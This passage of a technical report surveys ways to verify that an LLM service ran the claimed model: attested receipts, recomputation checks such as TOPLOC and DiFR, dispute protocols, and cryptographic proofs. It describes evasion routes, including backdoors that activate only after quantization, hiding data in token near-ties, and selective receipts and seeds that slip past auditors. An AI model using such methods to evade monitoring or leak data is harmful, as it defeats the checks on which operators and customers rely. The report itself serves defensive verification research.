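| CPU and GPU evidence for every response | about 208 hours |
| Hardware quote for every response | 6 to 9 hours |
| Software signature for every response | 3 to 81 minutes |
| One hardware quote a minute for a Merkle root | under a minute |

With the last method, the server builds a Merkle tree from the past minute's receipts, about 694 of them, and signs only the root. A customer needs 10 more hashes, or 320 bytes, to show that a receipt belongs to the tree. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that also uses one attestation for a whole batch.

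Customers who act on an answer as soon as it arrives need an individual signature, while an auditor who reads the records months later can use the Merkle root. A service can provide both. The main risk of a software key is theft, because an attacker can use the stolen key to sign false receipts on any machine until the operator replaces the key, so the server should change it often.

The fields and signature take up about 500 bytes. With labels and text encoding, a receipt might take 1 KB, so the example service would produce 1 GB of receipts a day, compared with 3.3 TB for a log of every GPU kernel launch.

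### From small classifiers to language models

Laminator runs a Python program called a *measurer* inside an SGX enclave. The measurer hashes each file while reading it, so nobody can swap the file between hashing and loading. It then runs the model in the same enclave and signs the hashes of the model, input and output. The verifier keeps a list of which enclaves it accepts, and for which kinds of claim.

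Other enclaves sign claims about a model's accuracy, its training or the makeup of its dataset. A verifier can combine these claims. For example, if one shows that a model scored 81% on a known test and another shows that a model with the same hash produced a certain answer, the verifier knows that the answer came from a model with that score.

Attesting accuracy or training added less than 0.4% to the running time. Attesting a single answer with a hardware quote added between 40% and 3,955%, with the highest figure for the smallest model, which finishes in under a millisecond. Software signatures reduced the overhead to between 17% and 117%. Most of the remaining overhead came from rehashing the model for every answer, which took 97 of the 102 extra milliseconds for the largest image classifier. A server could avoid this by hashing its weights once at startup.

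Laminator runs only on CPUs, and its largest test model was 59 MB. Training a 7.6 MB text classifier in the enclave took 59 hours, so the approach needed a GPU to handle language models.

PAL\*M uses a TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100. For a single answer, it attests hashes of the question, model, tokenizer and response, along with the GPU's evidence. For a conversation, it adds a hash of the full history. Neither attestation, as defined, includes the sampling settings or seed, so a verifier would need to get them elsewhere to repeat the calculation.

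### Hashing a dataset in random order

PAL\*M also attests training, fine-tuning, evaluation and *quantization*, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. Training creates a problem that inference doesn't have, because training software often leaves a large dataset on disk and reads its records in random order. The host controls the disk, so it could change a record after the CVM has hashed the whole file.

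PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when the program reads it. An extendable register would give a different final value for every order, even if nobody had tampered with the data. PAL\*M instead uses a *multiset hash*, which multiplies the hashes together:

$$\mathrm{MSH} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q,$$

where $d_i$ is record number $i$ and $q$ is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the verifier needs only one reference value.

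Including the record number in each hash stops the host from swapping records. If the host returns record 2 when the program requests record 1, and record 1 when it requests record 2, the product contains $h(d_2 \,\|\, 1)\,h(d_1 \,\|\, 2)$ and no longer matches. But the multiset hash doesn't show the order in which the program requested the records, so the verifier has to trust the measured code and the training settings for that.

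The method requires the program to read every record exactly once. For programs that read only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree. If a publisher has released only an ordinary hash of its dataset, PAL\*M can compute both hashes and attest that they belong to the same data. This took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a large text collection, so the full collection would take about 9 hours. The operator has to do this only once for each dataset.

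The paper reports overhead as a share of total running time. The table below converts it to extra time compared with the same operation in a CVM without PAL\*M.

| Operation | Dataset in memory | Dataset on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Computing statistics about a dataset | 0.02% | 74% |
| Preprocessing a dataset | 0.4% | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% | 6% |
| Fine-tuning three language models | 0.1% to 0.2% | 1% to 2% |
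| Evaluating them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 1% to 3% | 8% to 13% |

Adding a record to the multiset hash takes about 2.4 milliseconds regardless of the operation. This is a small part of the time it takes to train on a record, but a large part of the time it takes to preprocess one.

A single question took 1.8 to 3 times as long with PAL\*M as without it, while a session of 50 questions took only 4% to 13% longer. The slowdown is smaller over a longer session because PAL\*M hashes the model only once per session. Hashing the 15 GB Llama-3.1-8B took 27 seconds. At this rate, the example service would take about two minutes to hash its 70 GB of weights at startup. After that, each receipt would need only a few short hashes and a signature.

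The PAL\*M paper uses the Tamarin Prover, a tool for analyzing security protocols, to check that an attacker who controls the host and network can't forge or replay the evidence. In the formal model, the trusted software always computes the machine learning operation correctly, so the proof covers the exchange of messages but not bugs in PyTorch or the GPU driver. PAL\*M has run on only one GPU, whereas the example service uses 8.

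### Adding a safety test to the receipt

A model's hash means little to most customers, who would rather know whether the model passed a safety test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a system that adds the test result to each receipt. (It is unrelated to the similarly named script checker described earlier.) It has three stages:

1. *Preparation.* If the model is too large for the test enclave, another enclave quantizes it and signs the hashes of both versions.
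2. *Audit.* The provider uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score, along with the hashes of the model and test, in a *transparency log*, a public record designed so that anyone can detect later changes. Neither party sees the other's files.
3. *Use.* A new enclave loads the model and checks its hash against the log. For each answer, it signs the model's hash, the prompt, the response and the test score.

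Each user session gets a fresh enclave, so nothing remains from earlier conversations.

The prototype ran a quantized Llama-3.1-8B on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take four and a half minutes. The same model without quantization produced 202 tokens a second on a GPU. At the paper's prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches an ordinary CPU server. PAL\*M's results suggest that the lack of a GPU explains nearly all of the enclave's overhead, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU version could reduce it to about 5 times.

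The preparation stage lets a provider audit the quantized model and serve the original, on the grounds that one approximates the other. The enclave's signature shows that the quantized version came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. A dishonest provider could train a model that behaves well only after quantization, like the backdoors that appear only after compilation. An auditor should therefore accept a score only for the exact version served to customers.

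### What services sign in 2026

Several commercial services already issue receipts for individual responses, although the simplest ones cover much less than the list of fields above.

Phala serves models from confidential VMs. According to Phala's *Confidential AI API*, the service creates a signing key in the protected environment at startup and attests it together with the CPU and GPU. In an older format, which Phala still supports, the service signs only a hash of the request and a hash of the response. The current format is a receipt that also identifies the set of attested keys and records whether Phala's gateway verified the server that ran the model. On an endpoint reserved for confidential models, Phala refuses to forward a request if that verification fails.

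To verify a receipt, the customer hashes the exact bytes sent and received, including the formatting of a streamed answer, and compares the results with the two hashes in the receipt. Software that keeps only the text of the answer can't verify the receipt later. The request hash should cover any sampling settings that the customer sent, but it can't cover settings or instructions that the server added.

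NanoGPT, which resells access to many models, lets an account fetch a signed receipt for each chat request that ran in a protected environment. Its sample code hashes the request and response so the customer can compare them. NEAR advertises hardware-backed proof for every request. According to a copy of NEAR AI's instructions on skills.cat, customers have to check that a chat's signing address matches the one in the model's attestation. The same file lists instructions for verifying NEAR's gateway as still planned.

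Eigen Labs' receipts are weaker. According to the company's *Verify Signature*, the signature covers a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output. The name doesn't identify the weights, since the operator can attach any name to any model. The company also joins the four items without separators, which makes the signed text ambiguous. If a customer asks "Is it safe?" and the model answers "Not safe", the same signature would also be valid for the prompt "Is it safe?Not " and the answer "safe".

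A shared format would help prevent such mistakes. IETF's *AIR v1* (2026), an individual proposal and not an adopted standard, defines a receipt that contains the model's identity, hashes of the input and output, and attestation information. Ordinary tools can check the receipt's signature and values, but confirming that the signing key belongs to a protected environment requires hardware-specific evidence. A customer who skips this second check knows that somebody signed the receipt, but not whether the key belongs to a protected environment.

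### Cases that a simple receipt would miss

Suppose a receipt contains only the request hash, the response hash and the model's name. It would miss all of these cases.

| Case | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| A router sends the request to a smaller model | A hash of the weights, signed by the server that ran them |
| Someone alters the weights after the server hashes them | Repeated hashing of the weights the model reads, or recomputing the answer |
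| The operator changes the system prompt | A separate hash of the system prompt |
| A shared prefix cache contains another model's results | Cache entries labeled with the model, adapter and tokens |
| Speculative decoding relies too much on a small model | The small model's hash and the rule for accepting its guesses |
| An outside tool returns false data | A record of the tool's signed reply, plus a separate check of its content |
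| The server answers without a receipt | Sequence numbers and a single attested entrance |

If the router signs the receipt, it should first verify the model server's attestation and tie it to the encrypted connection between them. Otherwise, even a router that works correctly could sign a receipt naming a model that the server never ran.

**Altered weights.** Most systems hash the weights once, at startup, so they miss later changes. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a remedy for models that run on customers' own devices. A trusted timer regularly requests a check of a few randomly chosen layers and stops the application if no reply arrives in time. If an attacker changed one of 80 layers and each round checked four, the chance of escaping $t$ rounds would be

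$$\left(1 - \tfrac{4}{80}\right)^t,$$

which falls below 1% after 90 rounds. A GPU server has less need for sampling because it can hash all its weights every 30 seconds at little cost.

**System prompts.** A hash of the full prompt changes with every request, so customers can't use it to tell whether the system prompt has changed. A separate hash of the system prompt would stay the same until the operator edited it. To keep the prompt secret, the operator should add a long random value before hashing, because otherwise customers could test guesses at the text. Customers would learn only that the instructions had changed, and an auditor would have to judge whether the change was harmful.

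Many requests begin with the same text, so servers often process it once and keep the intermediate results in a prefix cache. Every hash in a receipt can then be correct even though part of the calculation was done earlier, for another customer. If the cached results came from a different adapter, the answer would come partly from the wrong model. The measured software should label each cache entry with hashes of the tokens, weights and adapter, and reuse it only if all of them match. Checking the labels wouldn't detect corrupted numbers in the cache, but recomputing the answer without the cache could.

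In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, which saves time. With the standard acceptance rule, the answers have the same probabilities as if the large model had worked alone, apart from rounding, so a receipt can fairly name only the large model. But an operator could loosen the rule so that the small model wrote more of the answer, so the receipt should identify the small model and the rule. It could also give the number of accepted guesses, since a sudden rise would be suspicious.

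A model that searches the web or queries a database depends on data from machines that the receipt doesn't cover. A receipt can include hashes of what the model sent to the tool and what it received. If the tool signs its replies, an auditor can also confirm who supplied them, but not that they are true. An agent may call the model dozens of times for one task. Each receipt should include the hash of the previous one, because otherwise the operator could leave out a step.

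### Missing receipts

An operator can also mislead an auditor by showing only favorable receipts. Suppose a model fails a safety question 80% of the time. If the operator asks it ten times, the chance of at least one good answer is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%.$$

All ten receipts are genuine, but the auditor sees only one. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest giving each nonce an expiry time and asking for a receipt that covers the whole session. The expiry time limits the number of attempts, and the session receipt reveals the earlier questions in that session, but the operator could still start several sessions and discard the bad ones.

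A better defense is for the attested server to number every receipt and regularly publish a Merkle root and the total count in a transparency log. Customers would check that the log contained their receipts, and auditors would look for gaps. The log has to be public because the operator could restart the server from an old saved state and reuse receipt numbers. Anyone could detect this by finding two published roots that covered the same numbers.

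Even a log without gaps covers only the servers that write to it, so the operator could answer some requests on another machine without logging them. Paying customers would notice this if their software rejected answers without receipts. An attested gateway could make evasion harder by holding the only key that clients accept for an encrypted connection. An auditor could also compare the receipts with the number of tokens billed, as with the counts of graph runs.

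These checks depend on customers who want receipts. When the operator is the one using the model, for instance to write code or run experiments, no outside party expects a receipt or pays a bill. A log can't show that such use never happened on a machine outside the system.

### Genuine receipts for bad answers

A receipt is evidence of where an answer came from, but it doesn't show that the answer is true or safe. In tests by Schnabl and colleagues, the quantized model gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases, and a correct receipt for a toxic answer would have been just as valid as one for a harmless answer. A test score in the receipt measures the model's average performance on that test, not the quality of the particular answer.

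A receipt also can't rule out a backdoor. If the developer trained one into the weights, the approved hash was computed from the backdoored weights, and they will match it. Duddu and colleagues point out a similar limit for training. Attestation can show that a developer ran a privacy-preserving training program, but if the program has a bug, the privacy guarantee may be false.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes a further problem that arises when weights are secret. In the cryptographic proofs it considers, the provider publishes a *commitment*, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The verifier accepts an answer if some weights match the commitment and produce that answer with the declared architecture, so the provider can commit to weights that make the model trivial to compute. Receipts have the same weakness if they contain the hash of a model that no auditor has tested,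 because customers can see that the hash never changes but not whether it belongs to the large model they are paying for.

### How much to trust the measured code

Receipts are useful mainly because they add little overhead and don't depend on the server's internal complexity. If the measured code is sound and its key stays secret, the output hash is the hash of the model's real output, however many routers, caches and GPU kernels were involved. Engineers can also replace a compiler or add a cache without redesigning the receipt, although the verifier must then approve a new software measurement.

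*FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proposes cryptographic proofs instead, dismisses a signed receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". This criticism is fair when the operator signs with its own key, but less convincing when attested software holds the key and the operator can't extract it. The paper also objects that attestation requires trust in the chip vendor's keys and firmware and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Those objections apply even to attested receipts. Phala tells its customers that they have to trust Phala, NVIDIA, Intel, the published code and the signing key.

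A lot of measured code has to be sound. In a typical server, Linux, the GPU driver, PyTorch and the serving program all share a virtual machine with the signing key, so an attacker who exploits a bug in any of them might be able to sign a false output. Chantasantitam and colleagues designed EVOLVE to detect such attacks, but it can't yet monitor a GPU.

Moving the key to a small, separate CVM that hashes requests and responses but runs no model code would make the key much harder to steal. But the small CVM can't verify which weights produced a response, so an attacker who controlled the model server could still send it a false answer and get a valid receipt.

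## Checking inference by recomputing it

A *recomputation check* runs some of the claimed work again on trusted hardware and compares the results, so it can catch a false answer that has a valid receipt. It gives direct evidence for claim 4 without requiring trust in the provider's server. The comparison is difficult because two honest servers often give different answers to the same request, even with the same weights and seed.

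### Why honest servers disagree

A model's numbers are mostly floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits (the *mantissa*) and a scale (the *exponent*). The computer rounds after each addition, so the order of additions can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits, and the score for the token "safe" is the sum of 100, 0.4 and −99:

$$(100 + 0.4) - 99 \;\to\; 100 - 99 = 1$$

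$$(100 - 99) + 0.4 \;\to\; 1 + 0.4 = 1.4$$

In the first line, 100.4 rounds to 100, so the 0.4 is lost. If the token "unsafe" scores 1.2, a model that always picks the highest-scoring token outputs "unsafe" with the first order and "safe" with the second.

Real differences are usually much smaller and, like those between compiled builds, change a token only when the top candidates are nearly tied. But an answer has hundreds of tokens, and each depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can change everything that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

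Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that language models' outputs vary because batch sizes change, not because the GPU's parallel threads finish in different orders, as people often assume. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical bits every time. The result changes when the GPU multiplies a row alone instead of in a batch of 2,048 rows, because GPU kernels divide long sums differently for different batch sizes. In a live service, the batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests, so the same question can get different answers at different times.

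The order of additions also depends on the type and number of GPUs and the choice of GPU kernels, and it can change with a different compiled build. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 80 distinct answers when it was run 1,000 times on the same prompt with random sampling turned off.

### Making the arithmetic repeat exactly

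One remedy is to use *batch-invariant* GPU kernels, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size. According to Thinking Machines, only matrix multiplication, attention, and a rescaling step called RMSNorm need changing. A batch-invariant matrix multiplication divides the result into tiles and computes all the sums for each tile on a single multiprocessor.

The drawback is that this can leave hardware idle. A 1,024 by 1,024 result has only 64 tiles of a standard size, so 68 of an H100's 132 multiprocessors would be unused. An ordinary GPU kernel would split the sums to use the spare multiprocessors, but this would change the order of additions.

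A summary on OpenAI's community forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, describes one test in which a job took 26 seconds on standard vLLM and 42 seconds, or 62% longer, with the new kernels. If the example service slowed down by the same proportion, it would need about 13 GPUs instead of 8.

That figure comes from the first release, and engineers have worked on the kernels since. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another program for serving models, built on those kernels. An early edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* listed support only for NVIDIA's H100 generation and newer. By mid-2026, vLLM also supported the A100's generation and some AMD and Intel GPUs. In August 2026, its developers' task list, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, still included improving performance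 and supporting prefix caching and speculative decoding.

The kernels haven't always worked as intended. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) tested several small models with vLLM's first version and found that none was batch-invariant on the machines used. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a vLLM test that sometimes fails on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs. The test compares two outputs that should be equal. A verifier who expects exact equality can't distinguish a bug like this from cheating.

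*LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, objects that batch-invariant kernels impose a fixed overhead regardless of how much of the workload needs repeatable results. That is a good reason to look for alternatives in general, but a weaker one for verification, because every response has to be repeatable if the provider must not know which ones the verifier will check.

Batch invariance also works only if the verifier has the same type of GPU and software as the provider. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) introduces RepOps, a library that gives identical results on different GPUs. RepOps does the additions for each number in a matrix product one after another, and computes many such numbers at once to keep the GPU busy. On A100 GPUs, RepOps slowed inference by 58% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 98% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

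RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU. The example service stores each weight in one byte, so switching to 32 bits would increase its weights from 70 GB to 280 GB, more than any one of its GPUs can hold.

### Comparing internal values within a tolerance

The other remedy is to accept small differences. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's answer through the model in one pass instead of generating its own answer, so an early difference doesn't affect later tokens. This is also faster than generation, because the GPU can process many tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput gain at 3 to 5 times. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a model trained on machines whose owners didn't have to trust each other, describes checks up to 100 times faster than generation, although this seems to compare elapsed time rather than total work.

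*INTELLECT-2* used a method from Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*. The provider saves a fingerprint of the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer:

1. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the output of the model's last layer and finds the 128 largest values. For Llama-3.1-8B, this output has 4,096 values.
2. It finds a polynomial that passes through the 128 points formed by the positions and values, and stores the coefficients. For the two points (1, 5) and (2, 7), the polynomial would be $y = 2x + 3$, and the provider would store only 2 and 3.
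3. The verifier recomputes the layer, finds its own 128 largest values and evaluates the polynomial at their positions.
4. The verifier rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it also compares the mantissas, which range from 0 to 127. It rejects the fingerprint if they differ by more than 10 on average or if the median difference exceeds 8.

The polynomial reduces storage from 6 bytes per point to 2. Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, so the example service would store about 4 GB a day. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. In a test of 2,000 answers, the exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

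| What differed between provider and verifier | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the GPUs or attention kernels | 28 at most |
| The model | 125 at least |
| A hidden instruction in the prompt | 67 at least |

With a limit of 38, the method made no errors in these tests. Ong and colleagues chose their limits after looking at some of the same data, so the error rate in practice could be higher. This hardly matters for detecting a swapped model, because the margin is wide. The margin is small for detecting 8-bit arithmetic used in place of 16-bit, and they expect to detect that reliably only if the provider and verifier use the same hardware setup and attention kernel.

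A valid TOPLOC fingerprint doesn't show that the model wrote the text. A provider could generate an answer with a small model, then run the large model over it once to produce valid fingerprints. This could be profitable, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider saves nothing if it has to run the correct model anyway. By their own figures, a pass over finished text costs only a fifth to a third as much as generating it.

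### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Token-DiFR, one of two methods that Karvonen and colleagues propose, also checks the random choice of each token. The provider stores only the answer and the seed. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to every score and taking the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $g_i$ is noise generated from the seed, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The verifier generates the same noise from the same seed. If the provider chose token $t^*$, the mismatch is

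$$\delta = \max_i z_i - z_{t^*}.$$

The mismatch is the verifier's total for its own top token minus its total for the provider's token, so it is zero when both choose the same token. If the verifier's totals are 12.31 for "cat" and 12.30 for the provider's choice, "dog", the mismatch of 0.01 is probably due to rounding. Rounding is a much less likely explanation for a mismatch of 3. The verifier caps very large mismatches, averages over many tokens, and compares the average with a limit derived from honest runs.

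Averaging over tokens is necessary because most tokens give no evidence of a change to the model. Even when the provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits, its token matched the verifier's 92% to 93% of the time.

The table below gives the *AUC* for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. AUC is the probability that a random dishonest sample looks more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

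| Deviation | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit record of the conversation (KV cache) | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.998 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.702 |

One 500-token answer from the example service would therefore usually be enough to detect a wrong seed or 4-bit weights, but the verifier would have to pool several answers to detect an 8-bit cache. The honest runs in this test came from several hardware setups, which made small deviations harder to distinguish. When the provider and verifier used the same setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature. The test didn't include a swapped model, which would presumably be easier to detect than a compressed copy of the right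 one.

Their other method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations, as TOPLOC does. The provider multiplies the activations by a random matrix to reduce them to a few numbers, and the verifier measures how far these are from the numbers it computes itself. The method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997 from two tokens. It needs 25% to 75% less storage than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. It doesn't check the random choice of tokens, so the researchers recommend using both methods where confidence matters most.

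They also tried Token-DiFR on five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B to the public, at temperature zero, so they needed no seed. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference model, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of an 8-bit version, as each company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score is evidence of a different configuration, not necessarily of dishonesty.

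Later work has tested larger models and made finer comparisons. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a test based on how far a model's scores are from those of the full-precision version. Its experiments include replacing a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an 8-billion-parameter one, and using 8-bit arithmetic where the provider had promised 16-bit.

*FlashProve-Next* reports the share of a dishonest calculation that fails a check, weighted by compute. When the provider used 8-bit weights, 3.3% failed if the verifier compared values at the ends of layers, but 68% failed if it compared every matrix multiplication. When the provider swapped the model, 100% failed the layer comparison and 82% failed the matrix multiplication comparison. The strictest of three versions of the check flagged at least 97% for every type of cheating tested. The tests used a 0.6-billion-parameter model and six prompts,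 so they provide little evidence about error rates in a real service.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

A verifier without enough hardware to run the model can ask two providers to do the same work. If their answers differ, a referee has to decide who is wrong. Arun and colleagues designed Verde so that the referee needs to rerun only a single operation. They describe it mainly for training, but it also applies to inference. For a 500-token answer, it could work like this:

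1. Each provider sends a hash of its state after every token. Suppose the hashes agree up to token 211 and differ at token 212.
2. Both providers rerun that step and send a hash for each operation in it, covering the operation's type, inputs and outputs.
3. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ and asks both providers for the details.
4. If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the model's published structure. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to the weights or to an earlier operation on which they agreed. If only the outputs differ, the referee runs the operation itself.

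With 1,500 operations per token, each provider would send 2,000 hashes, or 64 KB, and the referee would run at most one of the answer's 750,000 operations.

Verde requires the referee and at least one provider to be honest. If both providers return the same false answer, there is no dispute and the customer accepts it. If they return different false answers, the referee exposes one provider and accepts the other's false answer. The providers therefore need to be independent. Two that rent machines in the same data center could suffer the same fault, and two owned by the same company could collude. A company that keeps its weights secret would have to give them to a competitor or another outsider before anyone could use Verde to check its answers.

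The method also at least doubles the computing needed. Verde requires the honest parties' results to match bit for bit, so it uses RepOps, which adds further overhead. If the 98% slowdown for the 8-billion-parameter model applied to the example service, two providers would need about 32 GPUs in total to do the work of 8.

A dispute protocol that accepts small numerical differences could avoid the overhead of exact repetition. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) cites TAO, a 2026 system that checks floating-point operations this way, but notes that TAO doesn't prove in general that small errors in individual operations stay small across a whole model. If each of 80 layers could increase a value by 0.1% without failing its check, the final value could be about 8% too high.

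### How many responses to check

Most verifiers will check only a random sample. The reasoning is the same as for sampling GPU kernel launches. If a verifier checks each response independently with probability $p$, and $b$ responses are wrong, the chance that all of the wrong ones escape is

$$(1-p)^b \approx e^{-pb}.$$

If 1% of the example service's million daily answers are wrong and the verifier checks 0.1% of all answers, then $b = 10{,}000$ and $p = 0.001$. Assuming the verifier recognizes every wrong answer it checks, it finds 10 a day on average and misses all 10,000 with probability $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.005%.

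| Wrong answers per day | Found on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Sampling therefore works well against a provider that cheats routinely to save money, but it rarely catches one that falsifies a single important answer, so a customer who depends on one answer should have that answer checked.

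If a check detects a wrong answer with probability $d$, the chance of finding no wrong answers becomes $(1-pd)^b$. Lowering $d$ from 1 to 0.5 raises this chance from 0.005% to 0.7%, which is still low.

False alarms are a bigger problem for methods that use a tolerance. If 1% of honest answers fail the check, an honest service produces 10 alarms a day from 1,000 checks, and a service with 1% wrong answers produces about 20. The daily count varies randomly by around 3 or 4, so one day's results would be suggestive but not conclusive. After a week, the difference between 70 alarms and 139 would be hard to explain by chance.

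Pooling answers reduces false alarms but dilutes the evidence of rare cheating. If 1% of answers come from a compressed model and the verifier averages over ten answers at a time, about 90% of its pools contain no answers from that model.

Requiring exact repetition avoids this problem because an answer fails if even one token differs. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, models with 8-bit weights chose the same token as the 16-bit version about 97% of the time. If the mismatches were independent, the chance of all 500 tokens matching would be $0.97^{500}$, or less than one in a million.

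The two remedies also differ greatly in how much computing power they need. A sample of 1,000 responses contains 500,000 tokens, which the example service generates in 86 seconds. Checking each response in one pass would take less than 0.1% of the service's computing power. But exact repetition slows down every response, including the 99.9% that nobody checks. For most services, a tolerance is probably the better choice unless the slowdown falls well below 62%.

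### What a provider can still get away with

Recomputing an answer requires the model's weights, so customers can do it themselves only when the weights are public. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way to check proprietary models. The provider divides the calculation into blocks and records hashes of the values that pass between them. The customer chooses some blocks and reruns them inside a protected environment, which checks that the inputs match the hashes and that the results agree within a tolerance. This method still depends on attestation, and therefore on the hardware's keys staying secret.

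**Knowing the sample in advance.** A provider that knows which responses the verifier will check can compute only those honestly. The steps have to happen in this order:

1. The provider publishes a Merkle root that covers all its responses and fingerprints.
2. The verifier chooses a sample at random, in a way the provider could not have predicted.
3. The provider reveals the chosen entries, and the verifier recomputes them.

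Spot checks at temperature zero have the same weakness. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could use the right model for temperature-zero requests and a worse one for everything else.

The committed responses must also be the ones customers received. Otherwise a provider could send altered answers and commit to honest ones. The provider would save no money, since it would still have to run the right model for every request, but it might alter answers to insert propaganda or advertising. Customers can prevent this by comparing their receipts with the published root.

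**Choosing the seed.** A provider can try many seeds, keep the answer it prefers, and still pass every check described here, unless the seed comes from the customer's nonce, as recommended for receipts.

**Staying within the tolerance.** Ong and colleagues expect slight additional training or a small prompt edit to be much harder to detect than a swapped model. A backdoored copy that behaved almost identically on ordinary requests would probably pass too, unless the sampled requests included the trigger.

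A provider or an intruder could also use near-ties between tokens to hide information in answers. According to Karvonen and colleagues, an honest provider and verifier choose the same token over 98% of the time, and when they don't, usually only two or three tokens are plausible. If 2% of the tokens in a 500-token answer offered a choice between two, an attacker could hide about 10 bits in each answer. A million answers a day could carry 1.25 MB a day, which is more than enough to leak encryption keys, but leaking the service's 70 GB of weights would take about 150 years.

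TOPLOC can't detect a provider that relies too much on the small model's guesses in speculative decoding. Karvonen and colleagues outline a way to check one form of speculative decoding, but haven't tested it. The provider would have to record whether each token was an accepted guess, a replacement for a rejected one, or an extra token from the large model.

Customers could cheat too. Ong and colleagues note that someone might search for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors and use them to make an honest provider fail its checks. This matters most where providers lose money for failing, as in *INTELLECT-2*'s system of rewards and penalties.

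**Other work on the same GPUs.** Recomputing a response provides evidence about that response only. If the example service had few customers at night, its operator could use the idle GPUs to train another model or serve undeclared customers, and every recomputed response would still match. To rule this out, a verifier needs evidence about everything the GPUs ran, such as a complete log of GPU kernel launches.

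## Cryptographic proofs of inference and training

A verifier needs the weights to recompute an answer, and it has to trust the hardware that signed a receipt to rely on that receipt. A cryptographic proof requires neither. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights and attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone who has the commitment, the prompt and the answer can check the proof on an ordinary CPU. A provider that used different weights can't produce a valid proof, except with negligible probability or by breaking a standard cryptographic assumption.

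A proof is *succinct* if checking it takes much less work than repeating the calculation. It is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim. A *zkSNARK* has both properties and needs no back-and-forth with the verifier. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces a zkSNARK prototype, FlashProve, and lists possible uses ranging from consumer products to verifying compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

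Some systems don't hide the weights. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), each proof reveals a small random part of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover all of them. The example service would pass that number in 27 minutes if it proved each answer separately, so Sable only suits models whose weights are public.

### Sum-check on a two-by-two multiplication

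Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which many of these systems prove with the *sum-check protocol*. Suppose a provider claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

Call the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, and number their rows and columns 0 and 1. The formula $\tilde A(x,k) = 1 + 2x + k$ gives the entry of $A$ in row $x$ and column $k$, but it also has a value at other points, such as $x = 3$. The formulas for the other two are $\tilde B(k,y) = 5 + 2k + y$ and $\tilde C(x,y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy$. If the multiplication is correct, then for every $x$ and $y$

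$$\tilde C(x,y) = \tilde A(x,0)\,\tilde B(0,y) + \tilde A(x,1)\,\tilde B(1,y).$$

The verifier tests this equation at one random point:

1. The provider commits to all three matrices.
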